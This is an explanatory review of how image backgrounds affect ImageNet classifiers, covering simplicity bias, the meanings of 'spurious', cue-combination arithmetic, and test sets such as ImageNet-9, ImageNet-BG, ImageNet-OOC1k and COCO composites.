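# Image backgrounds in ImageNet classification: when they help and when they mislead

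## Why a background can predict an object's label

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a category, such as "whippet" or "school bus". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its error in predicting the labels. The labels don't mark which pixels they refer to. A photograph labelled "cow" usually shows a cow in a field, and the network can reduce its error by using the grass, the cow or both. The pixels of the object that the label names are the *foreground*. Everything else, including other objects, is the *background*.

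Much of the research on backgrounds uses ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs arranged by noun. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the subset that became the standard benchmark, which has 1,000 categories, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, with one label per photograph. ImageNet's makers searched for each category's name and synonyms on image search engines, added words from the broader category (for "whippet", also "whippet dog"), and repeated the queries in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch, Italian and other languages. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then voted only on whether each picture contained the object, not on its background.

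ImageNet photographs contain a fair amount of background. In the average category, one instance of the object fills 35.8% of the image, and in the 537 categories with the smallest objects the average is 24.1%. These figures come from bounding boxes, the smallest upright rectangles that enclose an object, so they include some background at the corners. They also count only one instance, and many photographs contain more. Everyday scenes contain more background than ImageNet images. *Scene recognition with CNNs* (2018) compares ImageNet, where images usually contain one big object, with a set of scene photographs that typically contain many small ones. In 2011, the organisers of the annual ImageNet competition added a task in which an algorithm must also locate the object, to test whether it had learned the object "rather than its image context".

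### Habitat, use and the photographer

Animals live in particular places, and wild animals make up 27% of the benchmark (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022, *Bugs in the Data*). Tools and furniture are also found in particular places, because people use them there. For example, a pot is more likely to be in a kitchen than in a bathroom, and a fire hydrant belongs on the street (*The role of contextual materials in object recognition*).

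People, like classifiers, use these regularities to recognise objects, though early evidence for this was disputed. In early experiments with line drawings, viewers detected a hydrant on a street faster and more accurately than a sofa on a street. Critics replied that the design ignored response bias, the tendency to give the expected answer whether or not one has seen the object. Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, mention later trouble replicating the effect, but still count context among the things that help people recognise objects.

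Photographers also create correlations between objects and backgrounds. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) used an automatic method for finding recurring visual concepts in a dataset. They report that about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtle images show the animal on a beach, and only 15% show it underwater. Leatherbacks spend almost their whole lives at sea, but photographers usually encounter them on beaches, so the backgrounds in this class reflect human habits at least as much as the turtle's. Similarly, in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) reproduce an ImageNet photograph of a proud angler posing with a tench, a freshwater fish. ImageNet has classes for "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but none for "angler" or "person", so the angler counts as background.

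Even a labelling mistake can create a background cue. The black-footed ferret is a rare nocturnal animal, but Luccioni and Rolnick's expert annotators found that nearly all of the 50 validation images in its class show domestic ferrets inside houses, so a living room in the background is good evidence for that label.

Because each ImageNet image has only one label, the boundary between object and background is partly arbitrary. About 29% of the images that *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) re-annotates either contain several objects or belong to a category with synonymous labels. In a photo of a crowded desk, the computer is part of the background unless the label is "desktop computer". The top models score higher on such ambiguous classes than they could if the original labels followed no pattern, which suggests that they have learned which object the label tends to name.

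The test photographs came from the same searches as the training photographs, so they share these regularities. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) notes that any correlation that holds in both training and test images can raise a model's score. We therefore can't tell from a high test score alone whether the model relied on the turtle or the beach.

### Simplicity bias

If both object and background predict the label, a network might learn both, but it may instead rely on the easier one. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment above) to learn simple predictive features first and rely on them. Researchers first discussed it as a benefit, to explain why very large networks do not simply memorise their training data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) examines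 its harms. The paper defines a feature as simpler when the best boundary a classifier can draw with it needs fewer straight pieces.

In their best-known experiment, Shah and colleagues stacked two small pictures into one image. One half was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the other was a car or a truck. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to tell the two classes apart. Four standard networks trained on these images all reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then shuffled one half at a time among the test images. Shuffling the digits ruined the predictions, but shuffling the vehicles had no effect. The networks had ignored the vehicles, even though a network trained on the vehicles alone got 95.4% right.

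In a second, more worrying experiment, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of several complex features allowed 100%. Small networks still used only the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy.

In photographs, a network might learn to recognise a green field because it is simpler than the shape of a cow, and never learn the cow's shape. Shah and colleagues name backgrounds as an example of a simple feature, but they only conjecture that their findings extend to real datasets. Unlike the stacked pictures, ImageNet has many classes that scenery cannot tell apart. It includes 120 dog breeds, for example, and a whippet and a beagle can both appear on a lawn. A network that learned only scenery would therefore keep making errors on the training images, and training would keep pushing it towards learning the animals. Popular synthetic test sets such as Waterbirds,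 which pairs birds with land or water scenes, cannot show how often natural cues mislead because their designers create the correlation deliberately.

It is also unclear whether backgrounds are simple. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that the literature uses several inequivalent notions of simplicity. *Position* (2026) reviews one in which networks first learn differences between the classes' averages, then how pairs of input values vary together, and only later more complex statistics. In that order, a network would learn a stretch of blue sea early but not a kitchen, and it is hard to see why a kitchen should be simpler than a pot. *Position* adds that the preference for simple patterns may come partly from the data, because networks may just favour frequent patterns, and the patterns that are frequent in nature, or in what people collect, may happen to be simple.

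Later work supports simplicity bias but suggests it is less absolute. In image tasks that depend on texture, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) finds that networks rely on a few coarse, slowly varying components of the image even though the fine detail predicts the label better. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digit-and-vehicle images and reports a way to find networks that do use the vehicles. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off in which a network learns a complex feature only when there is enough data for the better predictions to outweigh the added complexity. More data should then move networks away from crude shortcuts, but it can also lead them to learn complicated, unreliable environmental cues that they would not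 have learned from a smaller dataset. Simplicity bias is therefore a reason to measure how much ImageNet classifiers rely on backgrounds, not a substitute for measuring it.

### Three meanings of "spurious"

Researchers often call background cues "spurious", but they mean different things by it. In statistics, a spurious correlation is non-causal, meaning that two quantities go together by chance or because something else drives both. Machine-learning researchers seldom use that definition. Bell and Wang found it in only 12 of the 287 machine-learning papers they read on the subject. The other papers use practical standards, which Bell and Wang sort into four "frames", and one paper may use several. For image backgrounds, the four frames reduce to three meanings.

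- **Not part of the object.** This is how the relevance frame (104 papers) usually works in computer vision, where authors assume that the foreground is relevant to the task and the rest is not.
- **Unstable under distribution shift.** A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model trained on and those it meets in use. The generalizability frame (126 papers) condemns cues that stop predicting the label after such a shift.
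- **Unwanted by the user.** Two frames belong here, because both concern what somebody wants from the model: that it should do no harm (80 papers), and that it should use the cues a person would use (53 papers).

The leatherback's beach can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. It is not part of the turtle. Whether it is unstable depends on the next batch of photographs. More tourist snapshots would preserve the cue, while pictures from divers would make it less reliable. Whether it is unwanted depends on the user. Someone sorting holiday pictures may find it helpful, but a biologist surveying turtles at sea will not. A cue can also be part of the object and still be unwanted. Fur is part of an animal, but some researchers object when a classifier relies on fur texture and ignores shape, because people do not recognise animals that way.

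Instability has the most precise definition of the three. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood and colleagues (2023) call a feature stable if the probability of the label given the feature is the same in every environment, and unstable if it varies. The definition needs a list of environments, and Bell and Wang complain that authors rarely supply one. Without a list, calling a feature unstable is uninformative, because every correlation fails in some conceivable collection of photographs.

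The term "spurious cue" is clearest when it means only a feature that predicts the label but is not part of the object. Claims that such a cue is unreliable or harmful need their own evidence. Counting the spurious features in ImageNet therefore doesn't show how many cause failures, and finding out which cues stop predicting the label requires photographs from new settings. A spurious cue can even be legitimate if it keeps predicting the label where people will use the model and does not override a clearly visible object.

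### How much weight the background deserves

Probability theory gives an exact rule for combining two cues, provided that they are independent given the class. For cows and camels this means that, once one knows the animal is a cow, the details of its appearance carry no further information about the scenery behind it. Under that condition the log-odds add. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. For two classes, Eastwood and colleagues prove that

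log-odds(class, given both cues) = log-odds(class, given the object) + log-odds(class, given the background) − log-odds(class)

where the last term is the log-odds before anyone looks at the picture. The proof rests on Bayes' rule. Each cue multiplies the prior odds by a factor that expresses how much likelier the cue is under one class than under the other, and independence allows the two factors to multiply. The odds from a single cue already include the prior odds, so adding two such terms counts the prior twice, and the subtraction removes one copy. With two equally common classes the prior odds are 1 to 1, their logarithm is zero, and the term disappears.

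The rule also requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that if a cue gives a label 80% probability for a set of images, 80% of those images must have that label. The rule would give too much weight to an overconfident estimate from the background.

Trained networks sometimes score an image by roughly adding a score for the object to a score for the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fed a network composite photographs of birds, then the birds alone and the backgrounds alone. The network's raw scores for the bird and the background added up to roughly its score for the whole image. A network that combines the parts this way may still give each the wrong weight.

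When the cues are not independent given the class, the sum can go wrong in two ways. First, it can count shared information twice. Suppose that two background cues, sand and a yellow tint, are each 80% reliable but always agree, because the sand causes the tint. Together they give odds of 4 to 1, but the sum gives 16 to 1. If the object favours "cow" at 10 to 1 and both background cues favour "camel", the sum favours "camel", although the correct odds are 10 to 4 for "cow". Second, the sum can miss information that cues carry only in combination. If the label depends only on whether two coin flips match, neither flip alone predicts it, so each adds zero to the sum, even though the two together determine the label.

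Real photographs probably violate independence often, since a turtle underwater looks bluer and blurrier than one on sand. The right weights can then be found only from how object and background vary together within each class. How much the violation hurts performance in practice varies. In one synthetic test by Eastwood and colleagues, the object-like cue directly influenced the other cue, yet a method built on the addition rule scored 88.6%, close to the best possible score of about 90%.

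Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that cow and camel are two equally common classes. In half the images the object is clear, and judging by the object alone gives the right label 99% of the time. In the other half the object is unclear, perhaps because it is distant or half hidden, and judging by it alone is right 60% of the time. Judging by the background alone is right 80% of the time in both halves, and the two cues are independent given the class.

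When the object is clear, the odds that it indicates the right label are 99 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for the background. If the two disagree, the combined odds still favour the object's label by about 25 to 1. When the object is unclear, its odds are 1.5 to 1, so in a disagreement the background's label is more likely to be right. The best rule therefore follows the background only when the object is unclear. This rule's accuracy is 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 80% = 89.5%, compared with 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 60% = 79.5% for the object alone.

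If the classifier keeps this rule but the photographs change so that the background indicates the correct label with probability q, the rule's accuracy becomes 0.495 + 0.5q.

| Rule | q = 80% | q = 60% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 79.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Background only | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Background only when the object is unclear | 89.5% | 79.5% | 59.5% |

The combined rule helps whenever q is above 60%, which is the reliability of the unclear object that the background replaces. The background can therefore become much less reliable and still be worth using. At q = 20%, with most of the cows in the desert, the rule lowers accuracy by 20 points. The middle row is relevant to simplicity bias because at q = 80% the background alone scores slightly better than the object alone. A network that relied on only one cue could use the background without lowering its training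 accuracy, and its accuracy would then fall to 20% after the shift.

A background that is wrong four times in five is still informative, because a classifier that detected the reversal could predict the opposite label and return to 89.5% accuracy. Eastwood and colleagues tested this idea on synthetic data with two cues. One matched the label 75% of the time in every environment. The other matched it 95% and 70% of the time in two training environments, but 10% of the time in the test environment. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 9.9% in the test environment, and a method that used only the stable cue scored 74.9%. Their method used the stable cue's predictions as rough labels for the test data, corrected for the known error rate, and learned from them how the unstable cue now related to the label. It reached 89.2% without any true labels from the test environment. The method needs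 a stable, calibrated predictor to start from, which they call perhaps the greatest challenge in practice. For photographs, that predictor would be a classifier that already recognises the object without its surroundings.

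## Separating the object from its background

Researchers edit photographs to find out whether a classifier recognises an object without its surroundings. They hide the object and leave the scenery, or cut the object out and paste it onto another background, which makes a *composite*. For each edit, someone has to decide which pixels belong to the object and what should replace the removed pixels. Both decisions leave marks in the picture, and a classifier can respond to those marks instead of the scenery.

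### Finding the object

The simplest way to mark an object is to use the bounding boxes that ImageNet already has for many of its images. A box also includes some background, so a mask, which marks the object pixel by pixel, is more precise. ImageNet does not include masks, so Xiao and colleagues used an algorithm called GrabCut to make them for their test set, ImageNet-9. GrabCut starts from a box, estimates which colours belong to the object and which to the background, and repeatedly redraws the boundary between them. Nobody has to trace outlines by hand, but GrabCut works less well when the object and background have similar colours.

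Newer test sets take their masks from other sources, such as ImageNet-S, which supplies high-quality masks for ImageNet validation images, and COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of everyday scenes with a polygon around each annotated object. Cut-outs can still be flawed even with better masks. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) warn in *How Far Is Too Far?* that some of the objects they cut out with ImageNet-S masks are not perfectly coherent.

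### Filling the hole

The easiest way to fill the box where the object was is with black. This adds no scenery, but a large black rectangle is unusual in a photograph. Xiao and colleagues therefore also made a version that fills the box with more background. They found the largest rectangular strip of the picture outside the box, repeated it until it covered a whole image, and copied the matching part into the box. The repetition is visible, but the result contains only pixels from the same photograph.

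Inpainting, in which a neural network fills the hole with a plausible continuation of the surrounding image, looks much better. Xiao and colleagues avoided it because a network that has seen many flowers may learn to repair one by adding an insect, even when an insect was the object to be removed. They also note that inpainting can be slow and inaccurate when the hole is large, as it is in many ImageNet pictures.

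When Bersch and colleagues let inpainting software fill the masks automatically, it often produced duplicated textures, implausible structures or leftover pieces of the object. They therefore had a person select the region to remove, repeat the inpainting where necessary, and keep only the pictures that passed inspection, 1,137 in all. Inspection should catch a leftover tail, but it is less likely to catch a faint texture that a classifier associates with the object and a person would overlook.

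### The eight versions of ImageNet-9

ImageNet-9 has nine coarse classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each combines ImageNet categories that share an ancestor in WordNet, a hierarchical dictionary of English. "Dog" combines 116 categories and "fish" combines 16. Xiao and colleagues used coarse classes because the original categories have too few images with bounding boxes. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images, and random guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time.

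They made eight versions of this collection.

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle over the bounding box | Unchanged outside the box |
| Only-BG-T | Tiled background strip over the bounding box | Unchanged outside the box |
| No-FG | Black silhouette, from GrabCut | Unchanged outside the silhouette |
| Only-FG | Kept, from GrabCut | Black |
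| Mixed-Same | Kept, from GrabCut | From another image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Kept, from GrabCut | From an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Kept, from GrabCut | From an image of the next class in a fixed order |

The three Mixed versions use backgrounds from Only-BG-T, so each background has a tiled patch where its original object was, and the pasted object may not cover the patch.

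Mixed-Rand gives each object a background from a randomly chosen class, which is the object's own class about one time in nine. These matches are necessary because the backgrounds are supposed to carry no information about the label. In Mixed-Next, every background comes from the wrong class, but it is always the same wrong class for a given label, so a network trained on Mixed-Next can learn to predict the label from the background. One such network scored 8.2% on Only-BG-T, which is below chance, presumably because it had learned to answer with the class before the one the background suggests.

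Each photograph in the collection must have exactly one annotated bounding box. GrabCut must also work on it, at least for the versions that need a mask. For Only-BG-B and Only-BG-T, the box may cover at most 90% of the picture, since a larger box would leave little except the fill that replaces it. Xiao and colleagues then checked the test images by hand and removed bad cut-outs, cut-outs that kept much of their original background, and "background-only" pictures that still showed an object of the class, such as a second dog without a box.

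The training images were not cleaned in this way, so a network trained on the background-only versions may have seen some complete dogs and learned a little about dogs from them.

Xiao and colleagues also assembled a larger training set, IN-9L, from images in the same categories, with or without bounding boxes. It is about four times the size of ImageNet-9. It has no edited pictures, so networks trained on it are not exposed to edits such as black rectangles and pasted dogs until the test.

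### Size and outline reveal the object

A rectangle that hides an object still shows how large the object was. Size is a clue to the class, because some kinds of object usually fill more of the picture than others. To estimate how much this helps, Xiao and colleagues trained a network on Only-FG, whose images show objects on black with almost no scenery, and tested it on background-only images. It scored 23.6% on Only-BG-B and 22.6% on Only-BG-T, about twice the chance level. A network trained on Mixed-Rand, where the scenery is uninformative, scored about 15% on both. Xiao and colleagues suggest that an object's size may be harder to learn from pictures with busy backgrounds.

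The 23% figure is only a rough estimate of the size of the leak. It could be too high, because GrabCut leaves slivers of the old background around some objects, and the Only-FG network may have learned a little scenery from them. It could also be too low, because a network trained directly on images with black rectangles sees thousands of examples of how rectangle size relates to class, and could use that clue better than a network that learned about size from whole objects. Either way, 11% is too low a baseline for background-only accuracy, and a score of 25% on these images would be weak evidence that a network had learned anything from the scenery.

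An object's silhouette gives a network more information about its class than a rectangle does. Xiao and colleagues compared No-FG, which blacks out the object's shape, with Only-BG-B, which blacks out a rectangle around it. In their full results table, a network trained on IN-9L scores 55.78% on No-FG and 34.02% on Only-BG-B, a difference of 21.8 points. Their discussion puts this difference at about 13 points, but the tabulated values are the ones to use. The discussion may actually describe Only-BG-T, on which the network scored 43.60%, 12.2 points below No-FG. The same mix-up would explain why they call the scores of the network trained on Original similar on No-FG and Only-BG-B. That network scored 42.2% on No-FG and 32.9% on Only-BG-B, but 40.5% on Only-BG-T.

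Xiao and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the network recognises shapes. Shape recognition probably explains part of the difference, but No-FG differs from Only-BG-B in other ways. A silhouette is smaller than the box around it, so No-FG also shows the scenery in the corners of the box. And if GrabCut missed part of a leg, No-FG still shows that part.

The filling also affects accuracy. Only-BG-B and Only-BG-T hide the same region, the first with a black rectangle and the second with a tiled strip, yet the IN-9L network scored nearly 10 points lower on Only-BG-B. It had never trained on black rectangles, which seem to disrupt its predictions. Networks trained on the edited images did better with the black rectangle. One trained and tested on Only-BG-B scored 54.3%, while one trained and tested on Only-BG-T scored 50.3%. This is likely because a black rectangle shows the exact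 size of the box, while a tiled strip partly hides it. Black filling can therefore make the background look less or more informative, depending on whether the network trained with such filling.

### Pasting changes the answer

Pasting a cut-out object onto a new background avoids leaving a hole in the image but creates seams around the object. The cut-out may have rough edges and traces of its old surroundings, and its lighting may not match the new background. A *compositing artefact* is a change in a classifier's answer caused by the cutting and pasting rather than by the content of the new background.

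These artefacts can be larger than the effect under study. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on Original and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, a drop of about 20 points. The same network scored 82.3% on Mixed-Same, where the objects are also cut and pasted but the backgrounds still come from the right class. Mixed-Same is therefore the proper comparison for Mixed-Rand. The difference in accuracy between them is the *background gap*, here 6 points.

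With Mixed-Same as the control, the background gap could understate or overstate the effect of the scenery. The classes are so broad that Mixed-Same can put a penguin in a rainforest, because both source pictures count as "bird". Some of the accuracy lost between Original and Mixed-Same may therefore be a real effect of the scenery, which the gap would leave out. The gap could also include an effect of visible seams. If backgrounds from the same class tend to share colours, seams are more visible in Mixed-Rand than in Mixed-Same, just as a green fringe around a dog is more visible against the sea than on another lawn.

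### ImageNet-BG: some objects don't survive being cut out

In *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) used the masks from ImageNet-S instead of GrabCut and returned to ImageNet's original categories. They pasted the objects onto scene photographs from SUN397, pictures of textures, plain white, plain black and random noise. Their dataset has 434,121 images, including the unaltered ones. It groups the composites by background picture, so a user can test a whole class on the same background. They selected the real backgrounds in three ways and found no significant differences between the results.

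Their most useful addition is a set of human ratings. For each class, annotators judged the cut-outs for detail, cropping, size and distinctiveness, then gave an overall grade. Some classes received low grades. Across the models that Piekarek and Szyc tested, average accuracy on maypoles fell from 98.4% in the original photographs to 5.4% on plain and noisy backgrounds. Accuracy on neck braces fell from 73.7% to 0.4% on real backgrounds. A maypole may be hard to recognise without the dancers and the village green, as may a neck brace without a neck, so a classifier that fails on such a cut-out has not necessarily been misled by the new background.

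The losses are smaller for classes with better cut-outs. ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, lost 14.2 points on real backgrounds over all classes, but 9.3 points over the classes whose cut-outs had the highest grade. For ConvNeXt-L, the most robust network tested, the loss fell from 9.5 to 4.9 points. Classes with good cut-outs may also depend less on their surroundings, which could explain some of the difference.

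Cutting out an object can also raise accuracy. When objects were cut out and placed on plain and noisy backgrounds, average accuracy rose from 35.9% to 67.3% for hooks and from 41.0% to 67.2% for cartons. Each photograph has only one label, and cutting out a carton removes other objects that the model could label instead, so such gains are probably not due mainly to the removal of carton-like scenery.

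Testing objects on plain backgrounds partly controls for the effects of pasting. ResNet-152 lost 14.2 points in total, and 11.1 of those were already lost on plain backgrounds, so misleading scenery can account for only a small part of the total. But the 11.1 points include both the effect of compositing artefacts and the loss of helpful scenery, which a plain background cannot separate.

### ImageNet-OOC1k: degrees of mismatch

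ImageNet-9 offers a matching background, a random one or a fixed wrong one. Bersch and colleagues built ImageNet-OOC1k to vary the mismatch by degrees. Their measure uses the last layer of a classifier, which stores a list of numbers, or weight vector, for each class. Classes that the network treats as similar have vectors that point in similar directions. For classes i and j with vectors uᵢ and uⱼ, the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

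distance(i, j) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

They computed this for ten classifiers, put the results on a common scale and averaged them. For each background, they then ranked the classes by their distance from the object originally in it.

A background's position depends on the object that was removed from it, not on the scene. A living room from which a cat was removed counts as close to other cats and far from a sofa, although sofas belong in living rooms. Bersch and colleagues report that accuracy rose with distance on some backgrounds, more often those with human-made surroundings. They suggest that human environments are more varied than natural ones and so create weaker expectations. Their definition of distance could also help explain the result.

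The main experiments use 953,862 composites, made from 260 of the inpainted backgrounds and up to four cut-outs from each of 918 classes. The software scales each object so that its longer side takes up 50 to 60% of the corresponding side of the background, then applies size limits. It places the object at a random position, slightly varies its brightness and colour, and rotates some objects by up to 10 degrees. Because all objects end up roughly the same size, size is a weak clue to the class, but the scale can be unrealistic, with a ladybird as large as a bus.

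The object's size and position affect the result of any composite test. Both vary in photographs, partly because of the photographers' taste. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) study this variation and find that most of the pretrained models they tested relied heavily on the background when the object was small and far from the centre. A test with large, central objects is therefore likely to find less reliance on backgrounds than a test with small ones near the edge.

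Bersch and colleagues checked whether anything besides the mismatch could explain why accuracy fell with distance. They measured 18 properties of the composites, such as the object's size, its position and the complexity of its outline. Their correlations with distance were all between −0.027 and 0.027. When the researchers allowed each background and each cut-out its own level of difficulty, the fall in accuracy between the closest and the most distant classes shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points. About a third of the original trend therefore came from average differences in difficulty, mainly between cut-outs.

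Seams explained almost none of the rest. In a separate sample of 30,000 composites, the researchers measured how abruptly brightness and colour changed at the object's edge. Accounting for this changed the typical accuracy loss from 0.585 to 0.583 points per 100 ranks. That makes the green fringe in Mixed-Rand less of a worry, although the masks in ImageNet-9 are rougher. Bersch and colleagues could not rule out that particular pairs look wrong for reasons unrelated to meaning, such as an object photographed with flash being placed against a sunset.

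### The COCO composites: pasting the object back

Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, took backgrounds from parts of COCO photographs that contained no annotated object, so there were no holes to fill. Each background is a square in which a single material, such as grass or snow, covers at least 90% of the pixels. Li combined eight kinds of object (car, bus, dog, truck, cat, airplane, horse and train) with eight kinds of background (sky, tree, concrete wall, grass, snow, sea, building and clouds), using 100 cut-outs of each kind of object and 100 squares of each kind of background.

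Every cut-out appears once on each kind of background, which gives 6,400 composites. Comparing trucks on the sea with trucks on grass therefore means comparing the same trucks. Their size and position are also the same, because Li centred every object and scaled its longer side to 134 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. In ImageNet-9, the background varies from image to image within a class, so it is harder to tell which kind of scenery causes the errors.

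This control makes the images less realistic, since a square of grass is a much simpler background than a street or a kitchen. The test also groups ImageNet's categories unevenly under Li's eight labels, with 118 under "dog" and only one under "airplane". A classifier that mistakes a whippet for a beagle is therefore still marked correct, which may partly explain why accuracy on dogs barely changed on any background.

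To find out how much the pasting itself matters, Li also pasted each object back onto its own photograph. The only differences from the original are the blending at the edges and one extra round of cropping and resizing. Li excluded a classifier from the main tests if its number of correct answers on the 800 images changed by more than 8. Of the 20 classifiers set aside for these tests, 18 passed on the first set of photographs and 14 on a second set, so pasting alone shifted the scores of six classifiers by more than one percentage point on the second set.

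The check measures only the net change in correct answers, so a classifier that lost 40 and gained 40 others would pass. It also doesn't reveal a rim of grass left around a cut-out horse, because the horse is pasted back onto the same grassy field.

Li tested the edges separately on the second set, using a deliberately difficult arrangement of objects and backgrounds. Across all 20 classifiers, this arrangement lowered accuracy by 6.5 points with the original masks and 6.2 points with blurred edges. Across the 14 that had passed the check, it lowered accuracy by 6.6 points with the original masks and 6.8 points after Li trimmed one pixel from each outline. The edges therefore contributed little to the loss. The similar figures for 20 and 14 classifiers also suggest that excluding the other six hardly affected the result.

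### Which images answer which question

| Question | Images to use |
|---|---|
| How much does the scenery reveal without the object? | Only-BG-T, with about 23% as a stricter baseline than chance, or inspected inpainted backgrounds |
| How much does the outline add? | No-FG against Only-BG-B, although No-FG also shows more scenery |
| Can the classifier recognise the object alone? | Only-FG, or cut-outs on white, grey or noise, limited to cut-outs that people can recognise |
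| Does it matter whether the background suits the class? | Mixed-Same against Mixed-Rand |
| What if the background always suggests another class? | Mixed-Next against Mixed-Same |
| Does a greater mismatch do more harm? | ImageNet-OOC1k |
| Which kind of scenery harms which object? | Li's COCO composites |
| Does pasting alone change the answers? | Objects pasted back onto their own photographs |

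## How much the background alone reveals

*Background-only accuracy* is the share of images that a network labels correctly after researchers have removed or covered the object. Its meaning depends on how the network was trained. If the network trained on backgrounds alone, its accuracy is a rough guide to how much information about the label the backgrounds contain. If it trained on whole photographs, its accuracy shows how much it learned from the backgrounds while the objects were also visible. If the first network scored well and the second scored near chance, the backgrounds would be informative but ordinary training would make little use of them. When researchers cover the object with a box, the size of the box can raise both scores because it is a clue to the class.

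### Training on backgrounds

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, ran both experiments with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. They filled the bounding boxes with black and trained a network on the 289,031 images in which at least half of the picture remained. They tested it on all 50,000 validation images, blacked out in the same way. Its top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first answer, was 14.41%, and its top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right label is among the five best guesses, was 29.62%. Random guessing would give 0.1% and 0.5%. Some test images were almost entirely black, and accuracy was higher on images with smaller objects, where more of the background remained.

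An AlexNet trained on whole photographs scored 58.19% on whole photographs but only 3.83% when black rectangles covered the objects. It may have learned little about scenery, or the rectangles may have disrupted its predictions. The reverse test suggests that the rectangles matter, because the network trained on backgrounds scored 4.26% on whole photographs, even though these contain all the scenery it had learned from.

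The two kinds of training also produced different features. In a network that Zhu and colleagues trained on cropped objects, some units responded most strongly to specific things, such as a dog's face. Units in the background network responded to scenes that many classes share, such as an outdoor view common to jetties, viaducts and space shuttles. This difference was one reason the researchers then combined the two networks.

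Scores are higher on ImageNet-9, which has nine coarse classes. Xiao and colleagues summarise the accuracy of their background-trained networks as around 40 to 50%, where chance is 11%. This fits the networks' scores on unedited photographs, which ranged from 42.1% to 49.1%. Each network did better on the kind of edited image it had trained on, and the highest of these scores was 70.9%, for the black silhouettes.

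The scores on unedited photographs are more useful because nothing in those pictures marks the size of the box. The network trained on tiled backgrounds scored only 1.2 points lower on unedited pictures than on edited ones, so it had probably learned mostly about scenery. The network trained on black rectangles scored 12.2 points lower, which suggests that it had relied partly on the rectangle.

### A comparison with people

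Zhu and colleagues also asked people to guess the missing object. Few people can remember 1,000 ImageNet categories, so they merged them into 127 broader classes and invited volunteers familiar with these classes. The volunteers saw 256 images covering all 127 classes, and spent about two minutes and made up to five guesses on each.

| Images (127 classes) | AlexNet, top-1 | People, top-1 | AlexNet, top-5 | People, top-5 |
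|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 41.65% | 18.36% | 73.79% | 39.84% |
| Object only | 75.32% | 81.25% | 93.87% | 95.83% |

With 256 images, the sampling error on the human scores is about five percentage points either way. The 23-point difference on backgrounds is much larger than that, but the 6-point difference on objects, where people did better, is only just outside it. With about two images per class, the test can't show which backgrounds people find easy to interpret.

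The comparison is also uneven, because the network had trained on hundreds of thousands of blacked-out ImageNet pictures and the volunteers had not. It could learn how ImageNet's photographers frame their subjects, what the size of a black box suggests, and which of the merged classes are common. The result therefore shows that ImageNet backgrounds contain more information than people extract without practice, but not that networks naturally attend to scenery more than people do. The AlexNet trained on whole photographs would be a closer match to a person for testing that, but its 3.83% is a score on 1,000 classes and can't be compared with the volunteers' 18.36% on 127.

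### Networks trained on whole photographs

Xiao and colleagues tested networks on their tiled backgrounds. Five networks trained on the full ImageNet scored between 11.9% and 20.7%, while five trained only on whole photographs from the nine classes scored between 41.5% and 45.7%.

Part of this difference may come from the scoring. The nine classes cover 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and a network trained on ImageNet can also predict one of the other 630. Given a beach without its turtle, it may predict "seashore", a reasonable label that belongs to none of the nine classes. If such predictions count as errors, a network choosing at random among the 1,000 categories would be right about 4% of the time, not 11%. The ImageNet-trained networks would then have learned more about backgrounds than a comparison with 11% suggests.

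Bersch and colleagues tested networks on the inpainted backgrounds of ImageNet-OOC1k, using all 1,000 categories. Six representative networks averaged 13.3% top-1 accuracy, compared with 0.1% by chance. Across all 35 networks, top-5 accuracy reached about 40%, and the recent BEiT and ConvNeXt families scored highest. These backgrounds come from ImageNet's own validation images, so backgrounds from other sources might reveal less.

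### Wrong answers that are nearly right

Wrong answers on ImageNet-OOC1k backgrounds also give some information about the true class. Bersch and colleagues found that 25.48% of the wrong first answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the true one, measured by the same distance between classes that they used to order their composites.

If wrong answers were spread evenly over the other 999 classes, 2.5% would fall among the 25 nearest classes. Networks predict some classes more often than others, however, so the researchers also calculated a baseline that allows for this. They kept the answers fixed and shuffled the true labels among the backgrounds 1,000 times. On average, 2.86% of the wrong answers then fell among the 25 nearest classes, and no shuffle reached the observed share. The observed share is 8.9 times this baseline, and the ratio for individual networks ranged from 7.2 to 10.9.

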